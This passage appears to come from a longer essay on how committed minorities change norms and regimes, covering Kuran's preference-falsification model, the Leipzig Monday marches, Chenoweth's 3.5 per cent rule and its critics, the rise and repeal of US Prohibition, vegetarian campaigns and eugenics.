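Bringing down a government requires people to act together, whereas a family can give up female genital cutting whatever its neighbours do. In a 2013 talk, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth claimed that no campaign against a government had failed once 3.5 per cent of the population had taken part in its largest event. The claim helped to inspire the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. It seems to imply that a minority can succeed with a far smaller share of the population than the quarter of a group that overturned an established name. But most of these campaigns had many more supporters than marchers, and they needed soldiers and officials to stop obeying the government.

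### Why revolutions surprise everyone

In September 1977 a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability, but the Shah fled sixteen months later. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) shows that even the revolutionaries were surprised. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. Early in 1917 Lenin told a Swiss audience that older people like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution, and the Tsar fell within weeks.

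Kuran's explanation depends on the difference between a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, and their public preference, which they express openly. People who misrepresent their private preference to protect themselves are falsifying it. In his model, each person sides with either the government or the opposition. They gain companionship, approval and safety, which increase with the number of people on their side, and they also gain from being honest about what they want. No individual can expect to change the outcome, so people ignore it when choosing a side.

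A version with invented numbers shows what follows. Let S be the share of people who openly support the opposition, and let x be how much a person privately wants change, from 0 to 1. Supporting the opposition is worth 10S + 10x, and supporting the government is worth 10(1 − S) + 10(1 − x). The opposition is the better choice when

S + x > 1

A person with an x of 0.8 therefore stays loyal in public until more than 20 per cent of people have joined the opposition. If everyone has an x of 0.8, the government appears to have unanimous support, and each person's public loyalty gives the others a reason to stay loyal too. But if an accident brings 21 per cent into the streets, everyone else follows. Discontent might also grow without showing. If x rises to 0.9 for everyone, still nobody protests, although 11 per cent would now be enough to start the cascade.

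Kuran argues that relaxing repression can start such a cascade. The Shah gave the press more freedom to forestall criticism from US President Jimmy Carter, which made it easier for Iranians to discover how many of them opposed him. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* turns the theory into a computer simulation that, with some refinements, produces cascades that are rare but sweeping, as real revolutions are.

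The theory is hard to test on any particular revolution, because much of the evidence that people had hidden their opposition comes from what they said afterwards. Kuran expects people to exaggerate how early they turned against a fallen government, so his own theory is a reason to distrust this evidence.

The theory also gives little reason to hope that cascades favour good values. In the invented example, a person with an x of 0.3 would rather keep the old government but joins the opposition once more than 70 per cent have done so. The crowds that overthrew the Shah included communists, wealthy industrialists and Westernised intellectuals, and many of them did not want rule by clerics. The new government imprisoned or executed thousands of people who had demonstrated against the Shah when doing so was still dangerous. Kuran thinks the government had reason to fear its own supporters, since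 people who had hidden their views once could be doing so again.

### Mondays in Leipzig

The East German revolution came shortly after Kuran published this theory and fits it closely. Since the early 1980s, a small congregation had met on Mondays at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig to pray for peace. By the summer of 1989, growing numbers of East Germans were fleeing the country, and its communist leaders still refused to consider reform. On 4 September, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, about 1,200 people gathered at the church with banners calling for an open country. Several activists received prison sentences that month, which prompted protests elsewhere in their support.

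Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* describes the first march along the city's ring road. Police had blocked the way to the market and were apparently too surprised to intervene when the crowd went another way. About 5,000 people walked as far as Richard-Wagner-Platz and then turned back for no obvious reason.

| Monday | Approximate turnout |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 25 September | 5,000 |
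| 2 October | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| 30 October | 300,000 |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 |

Nobody counted these crowds precisely, and estimates for late October differ widely. The decisive evening was probably 9 October. Communist governments had always suppressed such protests by force, as Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* points out, and many people feared a massacre like the one in Beijing that June. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting in the city, but the authorities let the march go ahead. East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

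Each march that ended safely made the next one less frightening, as Kuran's theory would predict. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann adds another explanation in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, which covers 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. She argues that the crowds revealed how bad the regime was as well as how many people opposed it. On this view, a crowd has the most influence when it is larger than people expected and includes moderates, since extremists would have marched anyway. Later marches shrank because they had less new information to reveal.

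Leipzig's protesters were also lucky. Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but in 1989 the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. If the same hidden majority had come into the open a few years earlier, the cascade could have ended very differently.

### Counting campaigns

Famous successes such as Leipzig are a poor sample of protest movements. Chenoweth had the same doubt in 2006 at a workshop where the teaching relied on cases such as Poland and the Philippines. The political scientist Maria Stephan challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the matter, and they compiled a list of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006.

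A campaign had to involve at least 1,000 people and aim to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. It counted as a success if it fully achieved its aim within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) explains that these rules left out the American civil rights movement, which sought reform. India's independence movement counted as only a partial success, because the British took more than a year to leave.

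According to the encyclopedia entry *Erica Chenoweth*, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 2019 and found almost the same gap among 565 campaigns that had ended. About 51 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded outright, 16 per cent had limited success and 33 per cent failed, while 61 per cent of the violent campaigns failed.

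Alexei Anisin objects that the list of campaigns omits some failed nonviolent uprisings and some successful violent revolutions, according to *3.5% rule*, another encyclopedia entry. He also objects that "nonviolent" campaigns can include people throwing stones and burning cars. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have since widened and corrected the list. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) repeated and extended the original analysis in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*. They found that the estimates were unstable and gave no clear basis for believing that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, although they found no evidence that nonviolence backfires.

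One reason for caution is that campaigners don't choose their methods at random. They may march peacefully where they expect large crowds and hesitant soldiers, and take up arms where peaceful protest looks hopeless. Chenoweth replies that peaceful campaigns still have the advantage after adjusting for the type of regime, its military strength and how harshly it represses people. But nobody can adjust for how many people secretly oppose the government, which in Kuran's theory is the most important fact about a country and can't be observed.

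Success here also means only that the government fell or the territory became independent. Sudanese protesters brought down the dictator Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, but the army seized full power in 2021 and civil war broke out in 2023. Harvard Magazine reports that nonviolent campaigns were ten times more likely than violent ones to lead to democracy within five years. This comparison has the same weakness, since countries where people can protest peacefully may already be more likely to become democratic.

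### What the 3.5 per cent measures

The 3.5 per cent figure comes from the same list of campaigns and builds on earlier work by the political scientist Mark Lichbach. It measures how many people researchers could observe at a campaign's largest single event, usually a demonstration, as a share of the country's population. The activist archive Commons Library explains that it does not count everyone who took part during a campaign. It also excludes a movement's members and people who agreed with it, unless they were at that event.

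The popular version of the rule is stronger than the research supports. Robson (2019) told BBC readers in *The '3.5% rule'* that protests of this size had never failed to bring about change. Chenoweth (2024) calls the figure a description of past campaigns and a rule of thumb in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*. At least one campaign, in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014, failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. The animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere notes Chenoweth's other exception, a 1962 revolt in Brunei that mobilised 4 per cent.

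Campaigns can also succeed without reaching 3.5 per cent, as most successful nonviolent ones did. The 70,000 people who marched in Leipzig on 9 October were less than 0.5 per cent of East Germany's population of about 16 million.

In the United States, 3.5 per cent of the population is nearly 12 million people. Harvard Kennedy School reports that between 2 million and 4.8 million people, or roughly 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, joined the "No Kings" protests against President Donald Trump on 14 June 2025. An article in Convergence warns organisers that nothing will happen automatically if a later protest reaches 12 million. It is unclear whether the 3.5 per cent figure applies to a campaign that wants a new policy from an elected government, because Chenoweth and Stephan studied campaigns to overthrow a government or gain independence.

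### Turnout and support

Even if every campaign that reached 3.5 per cent had won, that would not show that 3.5 per cent is enough. Large crowds usually have much wider support behind them, and this support could be what defeats the government.

Suppose 70 per cent of people in one country want the government gone, and one in twenty of them attends a demonstration. In another country only 7 per cent want it gone, but skilled organisers persuade half of them to attend. Both demonstrations attract 3.5 per cent of the population. But a typical soldier with ten close friends and relatives would have seven who oppose the government in the first country, and fewer than one in the second. If past campaigns resembled the first country, their record is weak evidence about how a campaign in the second would fare. A movement that concentrates on reaching 3.5 per cent, instead of winning wider support,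 becomes more like the one in the second country.

Chenoweth makes the same point, warning that reaching the threshold without building a broader constituency does not guarantee success. The campaigns in the original data were not aiming at 3.5 per cent, because nobody had yet proposed it. Most also had to organise for years before they could bring that many people onto the streets, whereas a campaign today can use the internet to draw a crowd without that preparation.

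Turnout can also grow because a government is already losing. In Kuran's model, the last people to join are those who waited until it was safe, and some of them privately preferred the old government. Leipzig's largest march took place on 6 November, nearly three weeks after Honecker resigned, so it can't have caused his fall. A researcher who recorded only peak turnout would credit the people who joined after the greatest danger had passed.

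The 3.5 per cent figure doesn't conflict with the 25 per cent from the naming experiments. Confederates in the naming game never wavered, and they had to change the behaviour of people who had no wish for a new name. Protesters may march only once and give up when the police charge. They often represent people who already share their aims, and the government can fall without anyone else changing their mind. When 3.5 per cent of a population protests for something that 70 per cent want, its success is poor evidence that a committed minority can impose better values on a society that doesn't share them.

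### People who can refuse

Large crowds matter mainly because rulers depend on other people's work. A president cannot personally run the power stations, collect taxes or fire on a demonstration, and loses power if enough of the people who do these jobs refuse. Machines that could do the jobs would remove this source of pressure.

Kuran's model allows for this by giving some people's public preferences more weight than others'. Suppose a country of one million people has 10,000 soldiers and police, who together carry half the total weight. If 2,000 of them change sides, the balance shifts as much as if 198,000 civilians did. This could explain why a fairly small protest sometimes succeeds and a much larger one fails.

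Successful revolutionaries have often understood the value of winning over soldiers and police. Khomeini told his followers not to shoot at the Shah's soldiers, and urged them to attack the army "in its heart". In Petrograd in 1917, the regiments that usually protected the Tsar were away at the front, and the recruits who had replaced them stopped obeying orders after mixing with the crowds. When Serbs converged on Belgrade in 2000 to remove Slobodan Milošević, police ignored an order to fire. Some officers later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd.

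Workers and business owners can withdraw their cooperation too. In South Africa, strikes and boycotts by black people, along with foreign sanctions, led many white business owners to support the movement against apartheid. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China because of the coronavirus, and the government closed all but three crossings. A government can often wait for a march to end, but a strike by people it needs does more damage each day. Research by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking, described in Harvard Magazine, found that campaigns with very few participants can set off a cascade of defections if they choose their targets well.

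### How governments adapted

Nonviolent campaigns have become much less successful. Chenoweth found that about 65 per cent succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent did between 2010 and 2019, even though people started more of them than in any earlier decade. Violent campaigns did even worse, with 8 per cent succeeding. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, says that governments have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010. The figures probably differ because Chenoweth's count also includes campaigns with other aims, such as independence.

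In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements themselves. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010. Movements relied more on marches and less on strikes. Organising online gave them large crowds without a structure that could plan or negotiate. More than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third, which gave governments an excuse to repress them.

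By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more emphasis on a decline in defections, especially by security forces. Governments have learned from cases like Belgrade. They purge officers whose loyalty is in doubt and train soldiers and police not to sympathise with protesters. Some bring in outsiders, who are unlikely to have relatives in the crowd. Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain, for example, and Russia sent them to Kazakhstan. Governments also infiltrate movements to provoke violence, track organisers through their phones and social media, and share intelligence with one another. Both explanations may be right, since a smaller and less varied crowd has fewer ties to the security forces.

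Protests in 2025 had mixed results. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, expect the fate of democracy worldwide to depend heavily on movements led by young people. In Serbia, students led protests after a railway station canopy collapsed and killed 16 people. An independent crowd-counting group estimated that between 275,000 and 325,000 people gathered in Belgrade on 15 March, more than 4 per cent of the population, but the police put the figure at 107,000, or about 1.6 per cent. President Aleksandar Vučić was still in office at the end of the year. This is an imperfect test of the rule because the students had at first demanded accountability for the deaths rather than his removal.

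Madagascar's young protesters, angry about water and power cuts, never came close to 3.5 per cent of the population. They had been marching for about two weeks when an elite army unit refused to shoot at them and joined them. The president fled within days, and the unit's colonel took power.

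## Prohibition and vegetarianism: a win undone and a campaign stalled

The Leipzig marches, abolition and votes for women are famous successes, so this section balances them with two American campaigns that went less well. Opponents of alcohol won a constitutional ban, but the country repealed it less than fifteen years later. The campaign against eating meat has persuaded about one US adult in twenty.

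### Power from close elections

By the 1890s Americans had been campaigning against alcohol for about seventy years. In Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*, Daniel Okrent describes a movement with hundreds of thousands of supporters and too many causes. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union also promoted vegetarianism and public ownership of utilities, and the Prohibition Party had policies on forests and the post office. The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, wanted only to get rid of alcohol. The historian Jack Blocker points out in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006) that it did not even require its members to stop drinking. The League supported politicians who voted for its bills and tried to end the careers of those who didn't.

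Wayne Wheeler, who became its chief strategist, told a journalist that he worked as party bosses did, "with minorities". Suppose a share s of voters care only about alcohol, and everyone else chooses between the candidates on other grounds. If a "dry" candidate, one who opposes alcohol, gets a share d of these other votes, that candidate wins when

s + (1 − s)d > ½

If the League controls one vote in ten, 45 per cent of the remaining votes is enough to win. In a referendum on alcohol alone, the League's votes would count for only a tenth of the total. The left-hand side has the same form as the chance of hearing the new name in the naming game, but the League needed the other nine-tenths to keep voting on other issues, not to copy its members. If another tenth had voted only to protect drinking, the two groups would have cancelled each other out.

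The League first used this method in Ohio, where it opposed 70 sitting members of the legislature, nearly half the total, and defeated all of them. In 1905 it opposed the governor, Myron Herrick, who had won two years earlier by the largest margin in the state's history. Herrick had insisted on changes to a bill allowing local voters to ban saloons. The League held more than 300 rallies against him. The brewers sent their members a private letter urging them to help him, and Wheeler got a copy and sent thousands more to churches. Herrick lost, while every other Republican running statewide won. This is better evidence than most political anecdotes, because the other Republicans faced the same voters on the same day.

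National politics also suited the method. In *Constitutional Choices*, Ley and Clayton argue that close elections and unstable parties made single-issue groups unusually threatening. Prohibition Party voters never made up more than 2.2 per cent of the electorate, but they could have changed the results of the 1880, 1884 and 1888 presidential elections if they had all backed the runner-up. Neither major party ever endorsed a Prohibition amendment in its national platform, yet members of both voted for one by more than two to one. Ley and Clayton argue that this happened because alcohol divided each party's supporters and leaders used the amendment process to deflect the pressure.

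### The Eighteenth Amendment

Before 1913, taxes on alcohol provided up to 40 per cent of federal revenue in some years. That year Congress introduced an income tax, which made a national ban affordable, and the League announced it would seek a constitutional amendment. In 1914 the House of Representatives voted 197 to 190 in favour, well short of the two-thirds required. The League then spent heavily on the 1916 elections, and the new Congress proposed the amendment in late 1917. Thirty-six states, the three-quarters required, ratified it within 394 days.

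Okrent attributes the speed of ratification largely to the First World War, when many Americans hated anything German and the biggest brewers had German names. Wheeler secretly instigated a Senate inquiry, which found that beer money was funding a German-American association and had paid for newspapers. Blocker thinks the war played only a minor role, since most dry victories in the states and in congressional elections came before the United States entered it, and the crucial ratifications came after it ended. The war may well have led the state legislatures to ratify faster, but the League had already helped to elect the Congress that proposed the amendment.

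By then Prohibition had supporters with little else in common. The social worker Jane Addams supported it because of what drunkenness did to poor families, while the Ku Klux Klan supported it out of hatred for immigrants in the cities. The suffrage and temperance movements had long shared many members. Some white Southerners wanted to keep alcohol from black men, whose votes they also feared.

Many prohibitionists were as sure of their moral ground as the abolitionists had been. *From Prohibition to Regulation* compares their view of alcohol to today's view of heroin, as a substance that enslaves whoever tries it. They had reasons for concern, as Blocker reports that drinking per person rose by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913. Campaigners had also spent most of a century trying gentler methods, such as self-help societies and medical treatment, and concluded that these did not work.

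### Dry laws and wet habits

Nobody kept tax records of illegal liquor, so economists have to estimate drinking from deaths, arrests and hospital admissions. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, found that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose within several years to 60 to 70 per cent. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, estimate that the national ban reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by 10 to 20 per cent. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* concludes that the effect was modest and that drinking may even have increased.

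Estimates of how long any reduction lasted also differ. Miron and Zwiebel estimate that drinking returned to about its old level within a decade of repeal, but Blocker says it did not pass its earlier peak until the early 1970s. They may be using different baselines, because deaths from alcohol were already falling in the late 1910s. By most of these estimates, Americans drank less during Prohibition, contrary to popular belief, but it is hard to say how much less.

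The League was much better at winning over lawmakers than at changing the norm around drinking, which depended on what people did and what they expected of one another. Many of its voters were what Blocker calls "drinking drys", who wanted to close the saloons but keep serving alcohol at home. Some state laws had allowed this by banning the manufacture and sale of alcohol while letting people order it from elsewhere. Congress wrote the national rules, the Volstead Act, only after the states had ratified the amendment. The Act banned the sale of any drink containing 0.5 per cent alcohol or more, including beer that the brewers had expected to remain legal.

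Many voters therefore got a stricter law than they thought they had supported. According to the Newberry Library, one senator joked that Americans "voted dry and drank wet". People who follow a social norm do much of the enforcing themselves, by disapproving of those who break it. Prohibition lacked that help, so the government needed police, but it hired very few. American Heritage reports that in 1922 Congress paid for 3,060 employees, including clerks, to enforce Prohibition nationwide, and that in 1926 all the state legislatures together spent less than $700,000 on enforcement. New York's police commissioner once estimated that his city alone had 32,000 illegal bars.

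Prohibition changed some habits for longer than the law lasted. In 1939, 42 per cent of Americans told pollsters they never drank, and in the late 1930s two-fifths still supported a national ban. But in the 1920s novels and films began to make drinking look attractive, and many students came to see Prohibition as a rule imposed by a stuffy older generation. Closing the saloons, which had mostly served men, also made it easier for women to drink in public.

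### Repeal by a different route

Public opinion may have turned against Prohibition early. The Mob Museum cites a 1922 magazine poll in which 40 per cent wanted to modify the law and another 20 per cent wanted to repeal the amendment. In a 1926 newspaper poll, 81 per cent wanted modification or repeal. However, pollsters did not yet use representative samples, and Blocker points instead to how people voted. In 1928 they elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, over Al Smith, who opposed it. Blocker also notes that dry measures did well in state referendums after ratification. This is stronger evidence than the election, because people choose a president on many grounds, a fact Wheeler had exploited.

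Prohibitionists had promised prosperity, but after the Great Depression began in 1929, their opponents could promise brewery jobs and tax revenue for relief. The income tax that had made Prohibition affordable was bringing in much less. Franklin Roosevelt told voters in 1932 that taxing beer would raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Okrent thinks crime and contempt for the law had already turned much of the country against the ban, while Blocker thinks the Depression mattered most.

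The amendment still looked almost impossible to remove, because the country had never repealed one and thirteen of the 48 states could have blocked the attempt. Congress got around the state legislatures, where the dry minority was strongest, by sending repeal to specially elected state conventions, the only time it has used that procedure. Voters chose delegates by their position on repeal, so the elections worked much like a referendum on alcohol, and the League's supporters had no more influence than their numbers gave them. Time's *28th & 26th* reported 10.2 million votes for repeal and 3.2 million against after 25 states had decided. The whole process took less than ten months, so being in the Constitution gave Prohibition little protection once most voters wanted it gone.

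Historians still disagree about how far the prohibitionists were wrong. A critique from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blames the ban for organised crime, corruption and more dangerous drink, and finds no measurable gain in productivity. Blocker considers Prohibition a partly successful public health measure that might have survived if its supporters had allowed beer and light wine. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* calls it both a success and a failure, because problem drinking fell but many people found the loss of freedom intolerable. Better data would not fully settle the dispute, because people also disagree about how much freedom is worth giving up for better health. Repeal shows that the League had failed to secure lasting support, but not whether its cause was good.

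### Counting vegetarians

Prohibitionists got a law passed before they had changed most people's habits, whereas vegetarians have mostly tried to change habits one person at a time. Surveys measure vegetarians' progress in different ways. The Vegetarian Resource Group, an American advocacy organisation, asks people which foods they never eat. Gallup's *In U.S., 4% Identify as Vegetarian, 1% as Vegan* reports surveys that ask whether people consider themselves vegetarian.

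| Year | Never eat meat, fish or poultry | Call themselves vegetarian |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 and 1997 | About 1 per cent | |
| 1999 and 2001 | | 6 per cent |
| 2000 | 2.5 per cent | |
| 2003 | 2.8 per cent | |
| 2009 | About 3 per cent | |
| 2011 | 5 per cent | |
| 2012 | 4 per cent | |
| 2023 | | 4 per cent |
| 2025 | 3 to 4 per cent | |
| 2026 | 5 per cent | |

One series seems to rise and the other to fall, but most of the changes are too small to mean much. The Vegetarian Resource Group's *How Many Vegetarians Are There?* explains that pollsters advised the group to trust only changes of at least three percentage points. The rise since 1994 is larger than that, but the group has changed its survey methods several times. After the 2011 result, the group said in *How Often Do Americans Eat Vegetarian Meals?* that it could not tell whether the number was changing, and the next year's figure,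 reported by Faunalytics, was lower.

*How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?* (Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman, 2026) reports the latest survey, from January 2026, which covered 2,096 adults with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Five per cent were vegetarian, including 3 per cent who were vegan and so never ate dairy products or eggs either. The Vegetarian Resource Group's 2009 survey put vegans at 0.8 per cent, but its definition also excluded people who ate honey. Counting honey eaters as vegans would raise the 2009 figure to about 2 per cent, so most of the apparent growth in veganism comes from the change in definition.

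Younger adults offer campaigners a little encouragement. Mangels and colleagues found that 7 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 were vegetarian, compared with 2 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The gap could be the start of a slow generational change, or many young vegetarians could go back to eating meat as they age. Gallup, however, found no significant difference by age in 2023.

Meanwhile the number of animals killed for food has grown. Americans slaughter roughly ten billion land animals a year, about two billion more than in the mid-1990s, and nearly all of them are chickens. The world total is more than 80 billion, around ten times the figure for the early 1960s. Population growth, rising incomes and a shift towards chicken explain much of the increase. One cow provides as much meat as a hundred or more chickens, so a person who replaces beef with chicken for health or environmental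 reasons increases the number of animals killed.

### Cages, ballots and pledges

Advocates have done much better at changing how farmers keep animals. The European Union banned the barren "battery" cage for laying hens from 2012, although it still allows larger cages with perches and nests. More than 60 per cent of California voters supported stricter housing rules for farm animals in 2008 and 2018, as did more than three-quarters of Massachusetts voters in 2016. California's second measure banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in less space than the rules required, wherever the farm was. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2023.

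If vegetarians were about as common among California's voters as in the national surveys, meat-eaters cast more than nine in ten of the votes in favour. Like the drys who drank, these voters supported a rule stricter than their own behaviour, since most eggs on sale still came from caged hens. But the rule affected them only through higher prices, and officials can inspect a few hundred large farms far more easily than millions of drinkers. The rule could therefore work without a new norm among shoppers.

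Campaigners have also pressed companies directly by threatening their reputations. Hundreds of American food companies promised to stop using eggs from caged hens, most of them by 2025 or 2026. The share of the country's hens living outside cages rose from about a tenth in 2015 to about 40 per cent in 2024, but keeping all the promises would have required roughly two-thirds. McDonald's met its American target early, while several supermarket chains delayed or weakened theirs, saying that shoppers still chose cheaper eggs. Companies generally have a worse record on promises to improve the lives of chickens raised for meat, partly because these cost more to keep.

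The legal gains are also vulnerable to changing circumstances. In early 2025, when bird flu had made eggs scarce and expensive, Nevada suspended its ban on eggs from caged hens for several months.

### Why so few people have followed

The simplest explanation is that there are too few vegetarians, since 5 per cent is far below the quarter of a group that overturned an established name. But Britain's organised suffragists were less than 1 per cent of adult women, and under the League's formula, a candidate backed by a united 5 per cent could win a close election with a little over 47 per cent of the other votes. The formula applies only if everyone else is voting on other issues. A candidate who promised to ban meat would probably lose most of the other 95 per cent, so vegetarians could not use their votes as the League did, even if they all voted on this issue alone.

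Alternatively, eating meat may be more a habit than a convention. A person can stop eating meat alone, whereas someone who uses a new name alone fails to match anyone. This makes vegetarianism easier to start but gives others little reason to follow. Coordination matters a little, because each new vegetarian makes restaurants and shops more likely to offer suitable food. But if a lack of such food were the main obstacle, the spread of meat substitutes should have produced many more vegetarians. By 2019 four in ten Americans had tried these products, but Gallup found no increase in vegetarianism.

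How much the majority must give up seems more important. Most Britons owned no slaves, and ending the slave trade did not change what they did every day. Giving up meat would require almost everyone to change several meals a week indefinitely. This pattern fits the naming-game model, in which no minority is large enough if people value the old name highly, although diet is not a naming game. Voters approve changes that slightly raise the price of eggs, but few people give up eggs. Christopher Brown admits that he eats meat even though he cannot defend doing so, which suggests that even moral agreement may not be enough.

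This burden varies from place to place. In India, about four in ten adults call themselves vegetarian, and many of them have families and religious communities that expect it. A vegetarian norm can therefore persist once it exists, but it is much less clear how a small minority could create one where nearly everyone eats meat.

Animals also cannot organise on their own behalf, and the same might be true of some beings that people create in future. It helped earlier movements that enslaved people could rebel and that women who had won the vote could use it to defend their gains. Campaigners for animals have to supply all the pressure themselves, and to keep supplying it after they win. Progress is still possible, since many countries have laws against cruelty to animals.

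The campaign for vegetarianism may still succeed. Quakers took about eighty years to turn against slaveholding in their own community, and an observer halfway through would have seen little sign of success. How well a campaign has done also doesn't show whether its arguments are right, and this applies to the small number of vegetarians as much as to the League's victory with the Eighteenth Amendment.

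### Eugenics

Some committed minorities have won victories that most people now consider terrible. In the early twentieth century, a small network of scientists, doctors and philanthropists campaigned to improve the population by stopping people they considered "unfit" from having children. Like the prohibitionists, they saw themselves as humane reformers with science on their side. Indiana passed the first American compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty states eventually had one. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in 1927. Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 Americans under these laws, many of them poor or disabled women. An American eugenicist's model law influenced the one that Nazi Germany adopted in 1933, under which doctors sterilised about 400,000 people. The eugenicists succeeded through persistence, organisation and influential allies, as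 many admired reformers have, but nothing in that process tested whether their values were good. Their victories could also last in a democracy. Sweden kept its 1934 sterilisation law until the mid-1970s, about three times as long as Prohibition lasted in the United States.

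## What the cases share and where they differ

The following table compares how the changes came about, leaving aside whether each cause was good. Several entries are judgements that a historian could dispute.

| Case | Active minority | What it used | Was discontent already widespread? | Who paid | Did the victims act for themselves? | Time from first organisation to result | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
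| Naming experiments | 25 to 31 per cent of the group | Coordination | No | Players, a few cents each | No victims | One game | Not tested |
| Blue and green societies | A few unplanned instigators | Coordination | Yes | Everyone for a while, especially instigators | Yes | 31 rounds or fewer, in 28 of 54 societies | Not tested |
| AI agents | 0 to 67 per cent | Coordination | No, but agents had leanings | Nobody | No victims | One run | Depended on the leaning |
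| British slavery | Core probably under 3.5 per cent of adults | Persuasion, votes, later naval force | Disapproval was, activism wasn't | Planters, taxpayers, sugar buyers | Yes in the colonies, little in Britain | 20 years for the trade, 51 for full freedom | Yes |
| Votes for women | 0.3 per cent of women (US members, 1910) to almost 25 (New Zealand signatures) | Persuasion, allies' votes | Not at first | Men, who had to share power | Yes | About 8 years in New Zealand, 72 in the US | Mostly |
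| Footbinding | Under 0.1 per cent of Chinese people | Coordination, persuasion | Probably | Families that lost girls' handwork | No, parents acted | About 45 years in Tinghsien | Yes |
| Female genital cutting | Unknown | Coordination, persuasion | Varied between families | Families, if marriages suffered | Women acted for girls | Unfinished | Too early to say |
| Leipzig protests | Under 0.5 per cent of East Germans on 9 October | Refusal | Yes | The ruling party | Yes | Under ten years, with most growth in two months | Yes |
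| Prohibition | Party voters 2.2 per cent at most, League voters unknown | Votes | Partly | Brewers, saloon keepers, drinkers | People disagree about who they were | 26 years | No |
| Vegetarianism | About 5 per cent of US adults | Persuasion | No | Nearly everyone who eats meat | They can't | No general result | Nothing yet to last |

### Fast and slow changes

Change came quickly in the naming game, where people wanted to match one another, and in Leipzig, where many already wanted the government gone. A minority in such a situation needs to do little persuading. But discontent alone did not bring change in the baseline blue and green societies, where nobody could safely go first.

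How fast a change looks also depends on the starting date. Ye and Zino observe that an established norm often gives way in far less time than it had lasted, with adoption of the new norm following an S-shaped curve. Footbinding in Tinghsien took about 250 years to end if counted from the Manchu ban of 1665, but thirty if counted from 1889.

Where powerful people stood to lose, campaigners usually needed decades and help from events they had not caused, such as Pitt's death or the First World War. But New Zealand women won the vote within about eight years, and Madagascar's president fell within weeks.

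The number of people who had to give something up may have affected when resistance came. The planters were few, organised and well represented in Parliament, and they delayed abolition for years before it became law. Drinkers were numerous and poorly organised, and many of them resisted Prohibition by ignoring it once it was law. Two cases are weak evidence of a general pattern, but if it holds, a minority that makes millions of people give something up may find it easier to get a law passed than to keep it.

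### Percentages that measure different things

Shymanski and colleagues write that, in experiments, conventions typically tip when 20 to 30 per cent of a population is committed to the new behaviour. Andrighetto and Vriens discuss such estimates alongside the 35 per cent from the blue and green experiment, and call them all tipping points. But the 25 per cent in the naming game is a minimum size for the committed group, while the 35 per cent is a maximum for the tipping threshold if a society with no planted minority is to change. A higher figure would therefore make change harder in the first case but easier in the second.

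The 10 per cent figure is also a minimum for committed people, but it comes from a simulation with different rules. The 3.5 per cent figure refers to attendance at a single event and, according to Waging Nonviolence, comes mainly from people resisting regimes in the global South. Finnemore and Sikkink's third of states counts governments, so Iceland counts as much as China. The average of these five numbers, about 21 per cent, is not meaningful.

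### Argument and conversation

Philosophers have long given argument much of the credit for moral change. On this view, people change their beliefs, and then their behaviour, when someone shows them that a practice conflicts with principles they already hold. The Quakers' turn against slaveholding is the best example. The wider British campaign fits less well, because most Britons probably disapproved of slavery before anyone organised against it.

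The philosopher Philip Kitcher keeps conversation at the centre of his account but thinks people have seldom conducted it properly. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he describes morality as a "social technology" that our ancestors invented because their sympathy for others was limited. He thinks the abolition of slavery and the expansion of women's opportunities took longer than necessary, although acceptance of same-sex relationships came faster.

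Kitcher's remedy is a method he calls democratic contractualism. A situation is a candidate for moral inquiry if somebody resents that accepted morality allows it. People then try to approximate an "ideal conversation", which includes the perspectives of everyone affected, relies on the best available information and requires participants to take one another's needs seriously. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, sets out the method's eleven principles. Under one of them, a change is progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of such conversations.

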